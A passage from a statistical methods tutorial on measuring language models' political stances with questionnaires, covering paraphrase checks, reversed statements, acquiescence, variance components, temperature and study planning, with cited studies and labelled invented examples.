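The median does not depend on the spacing of the codes as long as there is a single middle answer. But the third model's median would be "agree" whether the other 40% of its answers were "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree". A small change in the answers can also move the median from "agree" to "strongly disagree", as happens if the share of "agree" falls from 51% to 49% and all the other answers are "strongly disagree". Model B's answers are split evenly between "neutral" and "strongly agree", so it has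 no single middle answer. Software would typically average the two codes and report +1, which again depends on the spacing.

Net agreement ranks A above B because it ignores the strength of B's answers. It also still lets one agreeing answer cancel one disagreeing answer. Reporting the strong balance next to it restores the information about strength and lets readers calculate the mean for any symmetric coding.

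The most direct check is to repeat the analysis under several codings. The researcher should choose the range before looking at the results, for example from b = a, where strength does not count, to b = 3a, where a strong answer counts three times as much as a mild one. With a fixed, the mean and the difference between two models both change linearly with b, so if either has the same sign at both ends of the range, it has that sign throughout. The researcher also has to recalculate the standard error for each coding. For the model that answers "agree" 60% of the time and "strongly disagree" 40% of the time, 100 independent runs with a = 1 give a mean of +0.2 with a standard error of 0.10 when b = 1, and −0.2 with a standard error of 0.15 when b = 2.

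If the conclusion holds across the whole range, the researcher can report the usual score and mention the check. If it changes, the break-even ratio is more informative than any single score. For A and B, the researcher would report that A agrees more unless a strong answer counts for more than twice as much as a mild one. A probit model is more useful when the language models use most of the response options and answer many statements, because it can then estimate the spacing from the data.

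## Writing paraphrases and checking that they ask the same thing

Averaging over paraphrases reduces the influence of any one phrasing, but only if all the versions ask the same question. A researcher can reword the instruction, reword the statement or reverse it. The table shows each change for the licensing statement.

| Change | Prompt | Answer from a consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| None | What is your opinion on the following: "Governments should license the training of the largest AI models" | agree |
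| Instruction reworded | How do you feel about the following: "Governments should license the training of the largest AI models" | agree |
| Statement reworded | What is your opinion on the following: "Training the largest AI models should require a government licence" | agree |
| Statement reversed | What is your opinion on the following: "Governments should not license the training of the largest AI models" | disagree |

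A consistent model should give opposite answers to a statement and its reversal, so the reversal is not strictly a paraphrase, and the researcher has to flip the sign of its score before averaging.

### Eleven wordings of one instruction

Gurgurov and colleagues gave their models the Political Compass Test with 11 wordings of the instruction and kept the 62 statements the same, although the abstract describes "11 semantically equivalent paraphrases per statement". Ten of the wordings come from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which varied the opening question, for example "What is your view on the following proposition" or "Give your verdict on the following proposition". The eleventh, "Please, pick one of the following choices", does not ask for an opinion.

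If a model's scores barely differ between these prompts, the opening line has little influence on them. This is not evidence that the scores are robust to paraphrasing the statements themselves. For example, "Rich people pay too much tax" might get a different score from "The rich are too highly taxed", and this design would not detect the difference.

Instruction wording is still worth testing. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* tried its ten versions on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 with the temperature at zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the output. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the economic and social axes when asked how it "perceived" the statements, and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. Both positions are left-libertarian, but GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that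 sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

A model can also be steadier under one kind of rewording than another. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 239 statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries. On a sample of 50 statements, Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as people were between the original statements and their paraphrases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the model and 0.90 for people (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But across six wordings of the instruction, the model took the same side every time on only 75% of all 239 statements.

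### Fixing the claim and checking the variants

Before generating paraphrases, the researcher should write down which parts of the meaning must not change. For the licensing statement, these include who acts (governments), what they do (require a licence), what the licence covers (training, not release), which models it applies to (only the largest) and how strong the claim is ("should", not "may"). A person or a language model can then write variants, ideally more than the study needs, because some will fail the check.

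The check matters because variants that sound alike can make different claims. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, had GPT-4o mini write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. One author then reviewed the paraphrases and adjusted about 7% of them. Their printed example asks whether higher education should be "provided at no cost to students". One of its paraphrases, which asks whether college should be free for everyone, is close to the original. The other four change the claim:

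| Phrase in the paraphrase | What changed |
|---|---|
| governments should "eliminate tuition fees" | names who acts, and covers only tuition |
| "fair" to offer university "without financial burden" | asks about fairness, and may include living costs |
| "publicly funded" college "for all citizens" | allows partial funding, and leaves out foreign students |
| students should "have the right" to attend without fees | turns a policy into a right |

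A model that answers yes to one of these and no to another may be responding to a real difference between them.

For each pair of versions, reviewers can ask whether a reasonable person could agree with one and disagree with the other. If they can describe such a person, the versions are different claims. If two or more reviewers work separately, the researcher can also measure how often they agree with each other.

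A stronger test is to have people answer the different versions of each statement. Ceron and colleagues gave six students the 50 sampled statements, each with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite. The kappa between answers to the originals and answers to the paraphrases was 0.90, which is direct evidence that the students treated the two as the same question. For the full dataset, native speakers read only a sample of 60 paraphrases, so a few that changed the claim could have remained.

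The last step is to remove near-duplicates, which give one phrasing extra weight. In an invented example, eight of ten variants differ by only a word or two and score +0.2 each, while the other two have different structures and score +1.0 each. The average of all ten is +0.36, but with only one of the eight near-duplicates it is +0.73. The researcher should make this choice from the text alone, before seeing any scores. Removing variants because their scores are unusual would make the model look more consistent than it is. (The next section covers how many paraphrases a study needs.)

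### From "ban" to "restrict"

In this invented example, a researcher has treated five statements about facial recognition as paraphrases.

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| Governments should ban facial recognition in public places | −1.0 |
| Governments should prohibit facial recognition in public places | −1.1 |
| Governments should outlaw facial recognition in public places | −0.9 |
| Governments should restrict facial recognition in public places | +1.1 |
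| Governments should limit facial recognition in public places | +0.9 |

The scores fit the clear position that governments should allow facial recognition under conditions, which means rejecting a ban but accepting a restriction. Their average is (−3.0 + 2.0) / 5 = −0.2, which could be mistaken for the score of a nearly neutral model that is very sensitive to wording.

The average of −0.2 is not the score for either claim, and it depends on how many variants of each kind are in the set. One more "restrict" variant with a score of +1.0 would raise it to 0. The researcher should report two scores, −1.0 for a ban and +1.0 for a restriction.

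Every ban is a restriction, so a reviewer may accept "ban" and "restrict" as paraphrases after checking only that someone who supports a ban would also support restrictions. Checking the reverse reveals the difference, since many people who want restrictions oppose a ban. Changes of scope can cause the same mistake. Someone who supports a ban in public places probably supports one in schools, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

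### How often rewording changes the answer

Alhetelah and Ahmad put their 200 questions and 1,000 paraphrases to five models, which had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero. For each question, they calculated the share of the five paraphrases that got the model's most common answer. This share averaged about 90–91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Random answers would score about 56%, because with only three options, at least two of any five answers must match.

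The study also compared answers to the originals with answers to the paraphrases using kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three steadier models, but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kappa can be low even when a model usually keeps its answer. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 90% of the questions in each set and "No" to the rest. Its answers would match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time by chance. If they match 88% of the time, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

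GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B may be like this hypothetical model, since their answers matched on 92.9% of the prompts. They may share many opinions, or both may say "Yes" to almost anything. The study had no reversed questions, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, wording each direct question three ways. A language model classified which side each answer took. Every model took opposite sides of at least one issue under different wordings. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so on one issue each and Mistral 7B on 11. This happened in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (19%). The changes were concentrated on a few issues, and eight of the nine models varied on whether India or Pakistan is justified in the Kashmir dispute.

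This study used a temperature of 0.9 and recorded one answer per wording, so some of the 42 changes may be random. Repeating each wording several times would have shown how often a model changes sides on an identical prompt.

Difficult questions may also produce more inconsistency. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested whether models keep a stable position on major societal issues that have substantive arguments on more than one side. The models rarely claimed to be neutral, but their answers were often incoherent.

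### Cancelling acquiescence with reversed statements

Averaging a statement with a reversed version can remove acquiescence (agreeing regardless of content), but rewording it does not. Let s be the score a model would get without acquiescence, and let a be the amount acquiescence adds.

- Original statement: s + a
- Reversed statement: −s + a, because the position changes sign but the tendency to agree does not
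- Reversed statement after reverse scoring: −(−s + a) = s − a

The average of the first and last lines gives the position, and half their difference gives the acquiescence:

((s + a) + (s − a)) / 2 = s

((s + a) − (s − a)) / 2 = a

In an invented example, a model scores +0.9 on the licensing statement and +0.1 on its reversal, so it leans towards agreeing with both. Reverse scoring changes the second score to −0.1. The model's position is (0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = +0.4, and its acquiescence is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. A researcher who used only the original statement would have reported +0.9, more than twice the correct score of +0.4.

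Acquiescence can also distort a comparison with political parties. Ceron and colleagues simulated a model that agreed with every statement, and found that it matched left-wing and centrist parties more often than right-wing ones, because right-wing parties disagreed with more of the statements. They therefore analysed the real models' "agree" and "disagree" answers separately. The models were closest to left-wing parties in both groups, so acquiescence alone does not explain that result.

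The tendency to agree may depend on the answer format. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. Multiple choice may have encouraged agreement, or free text may have encouraged disagreement.

Apparent acquiescence can also be a preference for the option listed first. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, concludes that such biases do not reflect shifts in moral judgement. If "agree" always comes first, a preference for the first option adds to the acquiescence term *a*, so reversed statements cancel it too. To measure the two separately, the researcher also has to reverse the order of the options.

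Acquiescence cancels completely only if the original and reversed versions have equal weight. With F versions in the original direction and R reversed ones, the average is:

mean = s + a × (F − R) / (F + R)

Ceron and colleagues' dataset has six versions of each statement: the original, three paraphrases, one negation and one opposite. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* combined these six with 12 versions of the instruction and averaged over the resulting 72 prompts. Four of the six versions run in one direction and two in the other, so a third of the acquiescence remains in each statement's score. Weighting the two directions equally, as with an unbalanced questionnaire, would remove it.

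### When the effects do not cancel

The derivation assumes that acquiescence adds the same amount to both scores, that the model understands the reversal, and that the reversed statement is an exact opposite. The table shows invented scores for a model whose true position is +1.4 in every row, on the scale from −2 to +2. Acquiescence is 1.0 in the second row and 0.4 in the others.

| Situation | Original | Reversed, after reverse scoring | Average | Half the difference |
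|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.4 | 0.4 |
| Answers hit the end of the scale | +2.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 | 0.8 |
| Model overlooks "not" in a quarter of runs | +1.8 | +0.3 | +1.05 | 0.75 |
| Opposite is easier to accept by 0.6 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +1.1 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the original statement would score 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4, but scores can't exceed +2. This limit removes 0.4 of the upward shift from the original statement's score, while the reversed statement's score keeps the full shift, so the average of the pair is too close to zero. The same can happen when the original statement's mean score is below +2, because some individual runs may be at the limit. Many "strongly agree" answers are a warning sign.

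Acquiescence may also be stronger for one version than for the other. If it adds 0.6 to the original and 0.2 to the reversed statement, the average is too high by half the difference, or 0.2.

If a model overlooks "not" in a share m of its runs, the average shrinks to (1 − m) × s. A model that always overlooked it would average zero, however strong its opinion. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, found that models of the time had difficulty with reversals. They compiled 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 psychological questionnaires and reversed each in two ways, by adding a word such as "not" and by rephrasing it without a negative word. In this test, 10 of the 15 models changed their answers as they should about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, or less often. All the models did worse on the rephrased versions,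 so avoiding "not" did not solve the problem.

A model can do well with paraphrases and still fail to reverse its answers. In the sample that Ceron and colleagues also gave to people, a perfect reversal would bring kappa close to −1.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
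| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

People's answers did not reverse perfectly either, perhaps because they misread some negations or because some pairs were not exact opposites. The human results are therefore a fairer standard for these statements than a perfect reversal (−1).

Reversed questions are often not exact opposites when researchers change more than one word. Alali and colleagues reversed "Was Russia justified" to "Was Russia unjustified", which is nearly an exact opposite. But they also paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, and someone can consistently answer yes to both. Reverse-scoring the second answer would make that person look neutral and acquiescent. Across all issues, the reversed questions changed a model's majority position in 27 of 216 cases, and some of these changes may be due to inexact pairs.

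Two statements can also leave room for a position between them. A model whose answers favor keeping taxes the same will disagree with both "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should fall." The average of zero is reasonable, but half the difference is negative, which wrongly suggests a general tendency to disagree. "Taxes should not rise" is a better reversal of the first statement, because someone who wants no change can agree with it.

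### Keeping only reliable models or statements

Some researchers use paraphrases and reversals as tests, and analyse only the models or statements that pass. The argument is that if one word can change a model's answer, the answer reflects the prompt more than any position. Shu and colleagues required a consistency of at least 0.6 on four tests, which covered both kinds of reversal, the order of the options and their labels. Of 15 models, only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed. The researchers chose the cut-off by inspecting the results, and Flan-T5-Large narrowly missed it.

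*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* began with 15 models and kept the six that passed, on average, at least half of six tests. The tests cover repeated sampling, paraphrases, negations, opposites, the order of the answers and the wording of the instruction. A model that agreed with everything would fail only the negation and opposite tests, so this rule does not screen out acquiescence. If its answers to the negated and opposite statements were reverse-scored, the model would average (4 − 2) / 6 = +0.33 on every statement despite having no opinion.

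The selection also affects the study's main finding, that the models' opinions rarely differ between five Western European languages. Translation is another form of rewording, so models that answer consistently across paraphrases probably also answer more consistently across translations. The finding covers only the six more reliable models, and the nine excluded ones might have shown larger differences.

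Ceron and colleagues selected statements instead of models. For each model, they analysed only the statements on which it passed every test. A model that always agreed would pass on none. To count as reliable, a model had to lean clearly to one side in 30 repeated answers, with a 95% confidence interval for the share in favour that included neither 45% nor 55%. This rule also excludes genuine neutrality, since a model that agreed in half its runs because it was evenly balanced would fail.

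Averages over the remaining statements therefore tend to overstate how strong a model's opinions are, and can even have the opposite sign from the average over the full questionnaire. Suppose a model scores +0.9 on three statements and −0.5 on seven, and only the first three pass. The average over the three reliable statements is +0.9, which reflects only the model's firm opinions, while the average over all ten is −0.08.

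Selection can also make models harder to compare, because each model is left with a different set of statements. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, the two smallest models had fewer than six reliable statements on most policy issues, so a score near zero could mean either a balanced position or too little data. Most models also agreed more often with the statements they answered reliably than with the full set. A researcher who selects by reliability can report the share of statements kept for each model and the average with and without selection, and can compare models on the statements that all of them answered reliably.

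## How averaging over paraphrases changes the mean and its uncertainty

The average over a set of paraphrases estimates the model's mean answer to those wordings. If the paraphrases are a sample from a pool of acceptable wordings, the average also estimates the model's mean answer to the whole pool.

The mean depends on which paraphrases are included. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested a preamble that included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models answered in chat, this preamble moved the scores of all 12 model variants 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end of a 20-point Political Compass axis. If a researcher treats such a preamble as another paraphrase and gives it a tenth of the weight, it can shift the average by up to 0.3 points.

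Averaging over a given pool of paraphrases partly cancels effects that differ between wordings, but it does not reduce an effect they all share, such as the effect of the word "license" if every paraphrase contains it.

### Fifty calls, three designs

Let m be the model's mean score over the pool. The score from one run is:

score = m + wₖ + eₖᵣ

Here wₖ is the effect of paraphrase k, and eₖᵣ is the random variation in run r of that paraphrase. P is the variance of the paraphrase effects across the pool, and E is the variance of single runs around their own paraphrase's mean. With K paraphrases and R runs of each, the overall mean contains an average of K paraphrase effects and an average of K × R run effects. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n. The two parts are independent of each other, so their variances add:

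variance of the mean = P/K + E/(KR)

Running the same paraphrases more times reduces only the second term, because every run of a paraphrase contains the same wₖ. The table applies the formula to three ways of using fifty calls, with invented values of P = 0.30 and E = 0.20.

| Design | P/K | E/(KR) | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 paraphrase, 50 runs | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.304 | 0.55 |
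| 10 paraphrases, 5 runs each | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.18 |
| 50 paraphrases, 1 run each | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

A researcher who treats the fifty runs of one paraphrase as fifty independent observations gets a standard error of √(0.20/50) = 0.06. This is correct for that one prompt but almost nine times too small for the pool. The researcher can't detect the problem from the data, because a single paraphrase contains no information about P.

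Pooling the calls also understates the standard error when there are ten paraphrases with five runs each. The usual formula, applied to all fifty scores, gives about 0.10 instead of 0.18. A simple remedy is to average the five runs of each paraphrase and treat the ten averages as the observations. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √10. It includes variation between paraphrases and between runs, so the two don't have to be estimated separately. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side of the mean with ten paraphrases, and 4.30 with only three, because there are fewer observations.

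If the ten paraphrases are the whole set of interest, repeating the study would use the same ten, so P/K drops out and the standard error is 0.06.

None of these figures includes a bias that all paraphrases share, and averaging over more paraphrases doesn't remove it. Suppose every paraphrase contains the word "license", which adds 0.4 to each score, so a model that would otherwise score +0.2 averages around +0.6. With one paraphrase, the standard error is 0.55, so +0.2 is well within the range of error. With fifty, the interval runs from about +0.4 to +0.8 and excludes +0.2.

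### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Researchers often want P itself, as a measure of how much a model's answers depend on wording. The variance between the paraphrases' average scores is too large for this purpose, because each average also contains some leftover run variation:

variance between paraphrase means = P + E/R

With the same invented values, this is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 for one run per paraphrase and 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 for five. If two studies test the same model, one with a single run per paraphrase and the other with five, the measured variance between paraphrases will be almost 50% higher in the first. A model whose output is more random will also appear more sensitive to wording than a less random model with the same P.

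To estimate P, researchers calculate the variance of the runs within each paraphrase, average these variances to get E, and subtract E/R from the variance between paraphrase means. In the example with five runs, that is 0.34 − 0.20/5 = 0.30. The result can be negative by chance when P is small, in which case researchers usually report zero. With one run per paraphrase, they can't separate P from E, so they can't measure sensitivity to wording. The standard error of the mean is still correct, however, so this design can still be the best one for estimating the score.

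### Wordings shared by all statements

For a whole questionnaire, the researcher can use the same K instruction wordings for every statement or write K separate paraphrases of each statement. The two designs can use the same number of calls but have very different standard errors.

An instruction such as "Give your verdict on the following proposition" may raise every statement's score a little and affect some statements more than others. Let W be the variance of the effects instructions have on all statements alike, I the variance of their additional effects on particular statements, S the variance between the statements' own mean scores, and N the number of statements.

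shared instruction wordings: S/N + W/K + I/(NK) + E/(NKR)

separate paraphrases: S/N + P/(NK) + E/(NKR)

Adding statements reduces every term except W/K. The table uses invented values of S = 0.60, W = 0.05, I = 0.25 and E = 0.20, with five wordings and one run. P equals W + I = 0.30, so that both designs have the same total wording variance for a single statement. The S/N term applies only if the statements are a random sample.

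| Wordings | Statements | Standard error, these statements only | Standard error, statements as a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 20 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Shared | 200 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Separate | 20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Separate | 200 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

When all statements share the same five wordings, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.05/5) = 0.10, even with thousands of statements. Gurgurov and colleagues combine 11 instruction wordings with 62 statements to make 682 prompts, but the study has only 11 observations to support a claim about other instructions.

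Separate paraphrases avoid this limit only for the parts of the prompt they vary. If a researcher rewords every statement but keeps one instruction throughout, that instruction affects every score, and the researcher cannot tell from the data by how much. Drawing a new instruction from a large pool for each prompt averages this effect over many wordings too.

Balancing the scoring directions can also reduce the shared term. An instruction that makes the model agree more with every statement acts like acquiescence, so its effects on positively and negatively scored statements offset each other. With 15 positively scored statements and 5 negatively scored ones, the effect on the mean is half of what it would be if all 20 were positively scored, and its variance is a quarter. Balancing does not cancel the effect of an instruction that moves the answers towards one political side.

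### When statements count as a random sample

The standard error should include the S/N term if the conclusion extends beyond the questionnaire's statements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats evaluation questions as drawn from "an unseen super-population". *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a similar reason for treating both questions and prompts as random: whoever built the test could have chosen other questions or worded the prompts differently.

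The term is unnecessary if the statements are all the proposals on a ballot, since there are no others to draw.

Few questionnaires are random samples of statements. Their authors choose them to cover a subject, or because people disagree about them. The S/N term therefore describes a hypothetical repetition in which similar authors choose the statements again. For a general claim, including the term is still a better approximation than leaving it out, but it cannot correct for a subject the authors overlooked. Messing makes the same point about safety tests, which can have small standard errors and still omit an important kind of harm.

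Statements on the same topic also tend to get similar scores. If 20 statements cover only four topics, and the researcher wants to generalise to other topics, the variance between topics is divided by four instead of 20.

### How small wording effects can dominate an average

Messing estimated variance components for several tasks with a statistical model that expresses each score as an overall mean plus effects of the question, the prompt wording, the temperature and the language model. It also includes effects of combinations, such as one wording with one question. Messing treated questions and wordings as random samples, and the temperature and language model as fixed choices by the researcher.

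In the safety study, three language models judged whether 141 responses from other models were safe. Each judge assessed every response eight times under each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, which took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. Prompt wording accounted for about 4% of the variance. The largest share, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, prompt wording accounted for only 0.5%.

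Even so, standard errors calculated in the usual way, from a single setup, were too small, by 43% for safety and 57% for MMLU in the April 2026 version of the study. In a third task, where models rated ideology on a Likert scale, the usual 95% intervals contained the target value only 49% of the time. Wording cannot explain most of these gaps, because the corrected standard errors also include differences between the judges or between the tested models.

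The small percentages for wording are shares of the variance of a single answer, so they can understate how much wording matters in an average, which shrinks some components much more than others. On MMLU, differences between questions were the dominant component, at 43.4% of the variance, while the prompt accounted for 0.5%. Averaging over 200 questions with one prompt reduces the question component to 43.4%/200 = 0.22% but leaves the prompt component at 0.5%, more than twice as large.

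Messing's simulations of different budgets fit this calculation. With one prompt, the error stopped falling once the design used all 200 questions, but it kept falling in designs that then added prompts. In another simulation, the usual intervals became less reliable as the number of questions grew, because the intervals narrowed while the effects of the chosen prompt and judge stayed the same size.

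### Three hundred configurations of the Political Compass

*Navigating the digital spectrum* found that the prompt had larger effects. It tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, varying the language, the preamble, the instruction, the order of instruction and options, the answer keys and the order of the options. When the models played political roles, it also varied the role's description. Together these choices allow 134,400 combinations. The study tested 300 per condition, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling so that every setting of a factor appeared about equally often. Each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times, and each of the five instruction wordings about 60 times.

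For each configuration, the researchers read the probabilities of the four response options and calculated the expected coordinate and its variance. They then split the total variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a configuration + variance of the expected coordinate between configurations

The study calls the two parts response entropy and prompt sensitivity. They correspond to E and P, but the unit is a complete questionnaire instead of one answer. Prompt sensitivity needs no correction for E/R because the expected coordinates contain no sampling noise.

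Changing the language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instruction wording, answer keys and option order also had measurable effects. Storing the model's weights at lower precision usually had the smallest effect. The economic axis had more response entropy than the social axis but less unexplained prompt sensitivity, so the two axes had similar total variance.

The average over 300 configurations is precise for the settings the study used, but less precise for other settings, because the configurations use only five instruction wordings. If the standard deviation between wordings were 0.5 points, this variation alone would give a standard error of 0.5/√5 = 0.22 for an estimate about instructions in general. Dividing by √300 would understate it as 0.03.

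### Why the estimates differ

The two studies varied their prompts in different ways. Messing had Claude Opus 4.6 rephrase one English instruction, and considers the resulting estimates a lower bound because these rephrasings may be more alike than ones written by different researchers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* changed languages, preambles and answer formats, and a stricter researcher would not count some of these changes as paraphrases.

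The tasks also differ. MMLU questions have correct answers that a model can learn, and 94% of the ratings in the safety study were "safe", so few answers were close enough for a rewording to change them. Rewording probably has more effect on responses to political statements that have no correct answer.

The share of variance due to wording also depends heavily on the unit of analysis. With the same invented values for shared wordings, the total variance of a single answer is 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.10. The effect that an instruction has on all statements (W) accounts for 0.05 of this, or less than 5%. For the average score on a fixed set of 20 statements, with one wording and one run, differences between statements no longer contribute, and averaging divides the components I and E by 20. The total is then 0.05 + 0.0125 + 0.01 = 0.0725, and W accounts for 69% of it. Two studies of the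 same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one reports shares for single answers and the other for whole questionnaires.

Even within one experiment, the share of variance due to the prompt can depend on what the researcher measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 4% of the variance in their number. Several prompts did more than reword the request. For example, one gave the model a creative persona and another included a warning against generic ideas. A percentage from one study is therefore a poor guide to the next, and a researcher who needs the wording variance for a questionnaire has to estimate it on that questionnaire.

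### Temperature

Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs nearly identical, but answers still vary between prompts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* recalculated the results of its four largest models for temperatures from 0 to 2 and found that the total variance from answers and prompts stayed roughly constant. At low temperatures, less of it came from random variation in the answers and more from differences between prompts.

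In an invented example, a model can only agree (+1) or disagree (−1). At temperature 1, it agrees in 55% of runs for half of the wordings and in 45% of runs for the other half. At temperature 0, it always gives the more probable answer for each wording.

| Temperature | Mean score, first half | Mean score, second half | P | E | P + E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
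| 0 | +1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The wording barely affects the model's probabilities, but at a temperature of zero that small effect determines which answer it gives. With ten randomly drawn wordings and 50 runs of each, the standard error is 0.05 at a temperature of 1 and 0.32 at zero. Repeated runs always agree at zero, so a researcher who checked only for that agreement would prefer the setting with the larger standard error.

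The total variance can change with temperature. If a model that agreed in 55% of runs on half of the wordings and in 60% on the rest were run at temperature zero, it would answer +1 every time. Both variances would be zero, but the mean would be +1 instead of +0.15. Temperature therefore affects what the average estimates as well as its uncertainty.

Temperature also affects some models more than others. The Gemma models' results changed little with temperature, which the study attributes to overconfidence acquired in training. For the Qwen models, lowering the temperature greatly increased the share of variance that came from differences between prompts rather than between answers.

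Reading the option probabilities removes the run variance without turning small differences in probability into opposite answers. In the table's example, ten wordings would give a standard error of √(0.01/10) ≈ 0.03.

Reasoning before answering may also lower the variance and change the mean. When the Qwen models reasoned first, their social coordinates varied less between prompts in all 24 comparisons, and the median standard deviation was 44% smaller. Their economic coordinates also moved 0.33 points to the left on average. The two modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

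### Planning the number of paraphrases and runs

A pilot study can supply the variances needed for planning. Messing recommends at least 30 questions, three prompt wordings and five runs of each, or about 450 calls. For a single statement, the researcher can then rearrange the variance formula to find how many paraphrases will give a desired standard error:

K = (P + E/R) / (desired standard error)²

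The next table uses P = 0.30 and E = 0.20 again, with a target standard error of 0.10. The last column assumes that writing and checking a paraphrase costs as much as 100 calls.

| Runs per paraphrase | Paraphrases needed | Calls | Total cost, in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5,050 |
| 5 | 34 | 170 | 3,570 |
| 8 | 33 | 264 | 3,564 |
| 50 | 31 | 1,550 | 4,650 |

If only the calls cost money, one run per paraphrase is always the cheapest design. If paraphrases are expensive, a few runs of each save more than they cost. The best number of runs is:

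R = √((cost of a paraphrase / cost of a call) × (E/P))

Here that is √(100 × 0.20/0.30) ≈ 8 runs, although using five costs almost the same. With fewer than 30 paraphrases, the term P/K alone exceeds the permitted variance of 0.01, so adding runs cannot bring the variance within the limit.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a larger planning example with simulated ratings. Three language models rate 120 requests by learners of English for appropriateness, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. Kishore measures quality as the share of the variance in the averaged ratings that reflects consistent differences between the requests.

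| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per request | Share reflecting consistent differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

Four calls with different prompts achieve more than five with the same one. The figures follow from the variances built into the simulation, so they illustrate the method and are no evidence about real models. Averaging over models suits this task because they all serve as raters. A researcher who wants to know what one particular model answers can't replace some of its runs with another model's. (Comparisons between models have their own formula, because some wording effects cancel in paired differences.)

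Kishore also built a shared bias into the simulation by making all the models rate longer requests higher than human raters would. The bias was apparent only in a comparison with the human ratings, not in the reliability figures, where part of its effect counted as a consistent difference between requests.

The estimate of P is the weakest part of any such plan. In Kishore's simulation, four prompts gave an estimated prompt variance of 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial therefore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. Even with ten, if the paraphrase means follow a normal distribution, the interval runs from about half the estimated variance to more than three times as much. Adding paraphrases helps little unless they have passed the equivalence check, because one that changes the claim can inflate the estimate and near-duplicates make it too small.

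The results of a pilot on one statement may not apply to another. If the pilot statement's score is close to +2, there is little room for the wording to change it, and P will be smaller than for a statement nearer the middle of the scale. Piloting several statements, including some that don't get extreme answers, makes it less likely that the main study will have too few paraphrases.

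## Telling a neutral model from one whose answers cancel out

A mean near zero can come from a model that always answers neutrally or from one that sometimes strongly agrees and sometimes strongly disagrees. In this invented example, two models respond to the same statement ten times.

| | Neutral model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 × "neutral" | 5 × "strongly agree", 5 × "strongly disagree" |
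| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 4 |
| Absolute value of the mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the absolute values | 0 | 2 |

The variance here divides the squared distances by ten. Dividing by nine, as for a sample variance, would give 4.4 for the split model.

The last two rows differ only in the order of the steps. Averaging the split model's codes first gives 0, and the absolute value of 0 is 0. Taking absolute values first turns every code into 2, so the average is 2. A researcher who wants to measure how strongly a model answers, regardless of which side it takes, has to take absolute values before averaging.

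### Where the answers cancel

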